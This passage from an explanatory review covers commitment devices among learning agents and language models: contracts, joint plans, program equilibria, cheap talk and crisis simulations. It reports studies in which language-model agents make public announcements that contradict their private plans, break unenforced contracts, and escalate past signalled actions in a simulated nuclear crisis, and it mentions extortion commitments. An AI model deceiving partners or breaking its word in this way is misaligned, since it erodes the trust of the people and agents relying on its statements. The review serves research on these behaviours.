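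The agents first trained under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which ones to propose and accept. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, groups of two, four and eight agents reached the highest possible total reward. Agents without contracts did much worse. So did agents that could only give each other rewards after the moves, because a selfish player who has already benefited from the other's cooperation has no reason to give anything in return.

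A later test of the same training method ended in mutual defection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the lack of a hand-designed set of contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues had fixed the form of the contract, so their agents only had to choose the size of the penalty for defecting. Their success therefore depended partly on designers who already knew what sort of contract would work.

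Christoffersen and colleagues note that their system has no concept of "breaking" a contract. Once the agents have signed, cooperating gives a higher payoff, even for a learner that gives no weight to the future. Signing is the evidence of commitment, because these agents, unlike Banfield's networks, could have refused the new payoffs.

### Committing to a joint plan

Zhu and colleagues' own method does without payments. Each round has three stages:

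1. Each agent proposes a move for itself.
2. Each agent sees both proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If both commit, the environment carries out the proposals. If either refuses, both choose freely.

Each agent learned to raise its own return, taking into account how its proposals affected the other's willingness to commit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the probability of proposing and committing to mutual cooperation rose to 1, while the probability of cooperating without a joint commitment fell to 0. The agents and payoffs were the same in both cases, so the cooperation must have depended on the commitment, which a cooperation rate alone would not have shown.

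The agents also learned which plans to refuse. They committed to plans in which both players would cooperate, or in which they would defect while the partner cooperated. They refused to cooperate with a partner that proposed to defect. With Banfield's payoffs, each accepted plan earns the agent 1 or 2 points and the refused plan loses it 1, compared with 0 for free play.

In another game, both players get 0 if they make the same move. If their moves differ, one gets 2 and the other loses 1. No outcome of a single round benefits both, but players who take turns getting the 2 points average 0.5 points a round. In games of 16 rounds, agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns.

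The agent that gives way first loses 1 point now to gain 2 later, which resembles a self-control problem. But the plan also binds its partner, who would otherwise take the 2 points and refuse to give way in turn. So the agent's acceptance of the plan is not evidence that it was guarding against its own later choices.

Some versions of the training penalised agents for proposing plans that would leave any player worse off than free play. Zhu and colleagues argue that this does not sacrifice self-interest, because agents can still refuse plans. However, the penalty steers agents towards plans that others will accept. Groups of two to ten agents trained with it agreed on more than 99 per cent of plans in a public goods game, and it may account for some of that agreement.

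### Contracts between language models

Tewolde and colleagues also had each language model propose its own contract for a single-round game, then held a vote to select one. The models earned an average of 0.80 on the study's scale, compared with 0.07 in ordinary single-round games and 0.59 in repeated ones.

The models could also delegate their move to a mediator, which followed a public rule based on which players had delegated. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegated and defect otherwise. Adding the mediator raised average earnings to 0.70. The games had only one round, so fear of later retaliation cannot explain either increase.

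The contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have earned if every player had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56. Agents can also fail to use a binding option because they play poorly. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best move but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared enforced agreements with unenforced ones. Two copies of a model had to cross a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the right colour for each move. One began with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they could promise to use their own chips for some of each other's later moves.

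Without enforcement, six models failed to make an average of 32 per cent of the payments they had promised, with rates from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. In some cases, the model had run out of chips. When a program enforced the agreed payments, the average joint reward rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

Haiku 4.5, the most reliable model without enforcement, accepted only 67 per cent of contracts, compared with an average of 86 per cent for all the models. How often a model accepts contracts is therefore a poor guide to whether it will keep an unenforced promise.

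A badly specified contract can reduce cooperation. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract written as code, and 46 per cent with one written in ordinary language. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but the models often refused further trades they still needed, citing the contract as a reason.

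*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) also found that language-model agents broke contracts when convenient, even though keeping them would have secured the gains from trade. It concludes that such agents will need real incentives to comply.

### Programs that read each other

A program can serve as a commitment if the other player can read it before play begins. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and returns a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

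*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the example of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against all other programs. With Banfield's payoffs, two CliqueBots earn 1 point each. A player who replaces one of them with any other program earns at most 0, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round.

CliqueBot is fragile because it defects if even one variable in the other program has a different name. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more flexible kind of program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. The random cooperation prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever.

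Against this program, a program that always defects earns 2 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, while one that always cooperates earns 1. Defecting therefore earns no more on average than cooperating if ε is at most 1/2, which means that the chance of a further simulation, 1 − ε, is at least 1/2. This is also the lowest continuation probability at which the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation in a repeated game with these payoffs. Oesterheld proved a general correspondence between such programs and repeated games, with layers of simulation taking the place of rounds.

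Other programs rely on proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots can each find such a proof and so cooperate, even if their code differs. But Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that even single games between programs can have counterintuitive outcomes. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) formalizes this kind of theory in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The formalization covers programs that are uncertain which program they face.

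*Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that code binds a player only if the other player can inspect all of it and nobody can change it afterwards. A neural network's weights are hard to read, but a language model can write a readable program to play for it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand such programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones.

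This test does not measure whether a model can tell a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one, which is the ability that matters most for commitment. Tit-for-Tat and a program that always cooperates both cooperate throughout with a constant cooperator, so the correct answer is the same for both. A model that could not tell them apart could not predict whether the other program would retaliate if it defected.

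Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play each other in the iterated game. In each of ten stages, the programs played ten rounds, and then each model saw its opponent's code and could rewrite its own. The programs examined their opponents' code most at the start and much less later, as the models settled on simple variants of Tit-for-Tat.

Readable code may have contributed little to the cooperation in this experiment. A program can play Tit-for-Tat using only past moves, and repetition already gave the players a reason to reciprocate. A single-round version would be a better test, because reading the other program's code would be the only way for a program to make its cooperation conditional.

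### Promises without enforcement

If nothing enforces an agent's announcement, researchers can measure whether the agent acts on it. Game theorists call such announcements cheap talk, because they don't bind anyone or directly affect the payoffs. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that cheap talk can be informative if the players' interests are aligned enough. Their interests are not aligned enough in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. With Banfield's payoffs, a player gains 2 points from the partner's cooperation whatever that player does, so even a player who intends to defect has a reason to promise cooperation.

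Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds each. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. The share of moves that contradicted the announcement varied greatly from game to game:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
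| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90 per cent of the breaks were already in the models' private plans. However, the prompt asked the models separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

An agent that breaks its announcement may be cooperating rather than defecting. In one of the games, diners split a bill equally, so each prefers an expensive meal whatever the others order, but all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. GPT-5.2 usually announced a cheap meal and ordered an expensive one. Llama usually did the reverse, so it broke its announcements about as often but received nearly the full payoff for mutual cooperation.

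Agents can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played this game together, about 90 per cent of their first announcements were false. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced that they would order the expensive meal, and they kept ordering it.

Some broken promises are weak evidence of an agent's intentions. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) assigned announcements to the models, so a model that contradicted its announcement was not breaking a promise it had chosen to make. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things their setup does not allow them to do, such as acting after they have stopped running.

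Keeping a promise can also be a mistake. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that smaller models kept promises even after the recipient had released them. Larger models and those that reason before answering dropped promises when anyone told them to. Counting kept promises would make the smaller models look more trustworthy, although neither group correctly recognised who could release them.

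### Threats in a simulated crisis

Agents can use announcements to threaten as well as to reassure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model publicly signalled an intended action and privately chose an actual one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled 72 to 75 per cent of the time, and Gemini did so 50 per cent of the time. Claude's average hides a large difference between low and high stakes. On Payne's scale, the use of tactical nuclear weapons begins at 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000:

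| Level | Matched the signal | Did less | Did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200–500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Testing Claude only at low stakes would have given far too favourable an impression. But some of the mismatches between signals and actions may have been accidents, because the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. In one game, Payne lists GPT-5.2's action as 1,000 although the model had both signalled and chosen 725.

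The models' threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions. A reputation for keeping one's word did not necessarily help either. In the four games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reliably signalled restraint and acted with restraint, but its opponents took advantage and it lost every game. Much the same happens to a player who commits unconditionally to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

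Payne compared models' signals with their actions to study Schelling's ideas about commitment, and found that the models often wrote about commitment in their reasoning. But a signal left all of a model's options open, so the gap between signals and actions measures how far the model's signals could be trusted, rather than its willingness to bind itself.

An agent that can bind itself might use that power to exploit others. For example, it could commit to an extortion strategy, so that its partner's best reply is to cooperate on unequal terms. Experimenters therefore need to record what an agent commits to, not just how often.

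### A test that separates the motives

In all the tests of binding moves described above, the other player knows about the commitment. To test for self-control as well, an experimenter could add one that the partner never learns about. Suppose that an agent plays with Banfield's payoffs (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1) and receives two kinds of offer before the game:

- **A contract.** If both players accept, each pays 0.2 points and has to cooperate in every round. If either refuses, both are free and pay nothing. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) models a similar agreement, although it does not bind the players.
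- **A private lock.** The agent pays 0.2 points and can no longer defect. Its partner does not find out.

The experimenter makes each offer before a single-round game and before a repeated game in which the chance of another round is always 0.6. The fee comes out of the first round's payoff. The agent knows the rules of its partner, a program that accepts every contract. Without a contract, the program defects in the single-round game, but in the repeated game it cooperates until the agent defects and then always defects.

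An agent that values all future points equally, apart from the chance that the game will end, can expect these totals:

| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, one round | 0.8 | 0 |
| Contract, repeated game | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Private lock, one round | −1.2 | 0 |
| Private lock, repeated game | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Such an agent should accept only the single-round contract, because in the repeated game it cooperates without any commitment. This pattern would show that the agent binds itself in order to influence its partner, since it pays for a restriction when the restriction changes what the partner does and refuses otherwise.

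Suppose the agent also halves the value of any delayed reward. In the repeated game, it will defect when the first round arrives and earn only 2 points. Well before the game, all the rewards are delayed, so it halves them all and prefers 2.3 points to 2. It should therefore accept the private lock before the repeated game but still refuse it before the single-round game. That pattern would be evidence that the agent was binding itself against its own later choice.

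The experimenter would need to confirm that the agent defects in the repeated game when it has no lock. The timing of the offer also matters, because an agent may want the lock only to prevent mistakes. If an agent means to cooperate but defects by accident in one round out of four, it can expect about 2.27 points without the lock, so it should accept the lock however late the offer comes. But the agent that halves delayed rewards should refuse if the offer comes just as the first round begins, because it then values the locked game at 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.55 and defecting at 2.

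Other patterns would show neither motive. An agent that accepts all four offers may accept anything, since taking the lock in the single-round game lowers its score by 1.2 points. An agent that refuses all four may not understand the single-round contract, which offered it an easy gain. The experimenter should also offer a lock that forces the agent to defect, because some of Locey and Rachlin's participants paid for a commitment of that kind. With a language model, the experimenter should vary the wording and order of the options too.

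These choices would not show whether the agent keeps its promises, because the rules enforce both the contract and the lock. To test that, the experimenter could replace the single-round contract with an unenforced promise and use a partner that cooperates if it receives one. The agent would then earn 1 point for keeping the promise and 2 for breaking it, so an agent that signs the contract might well break the promise.
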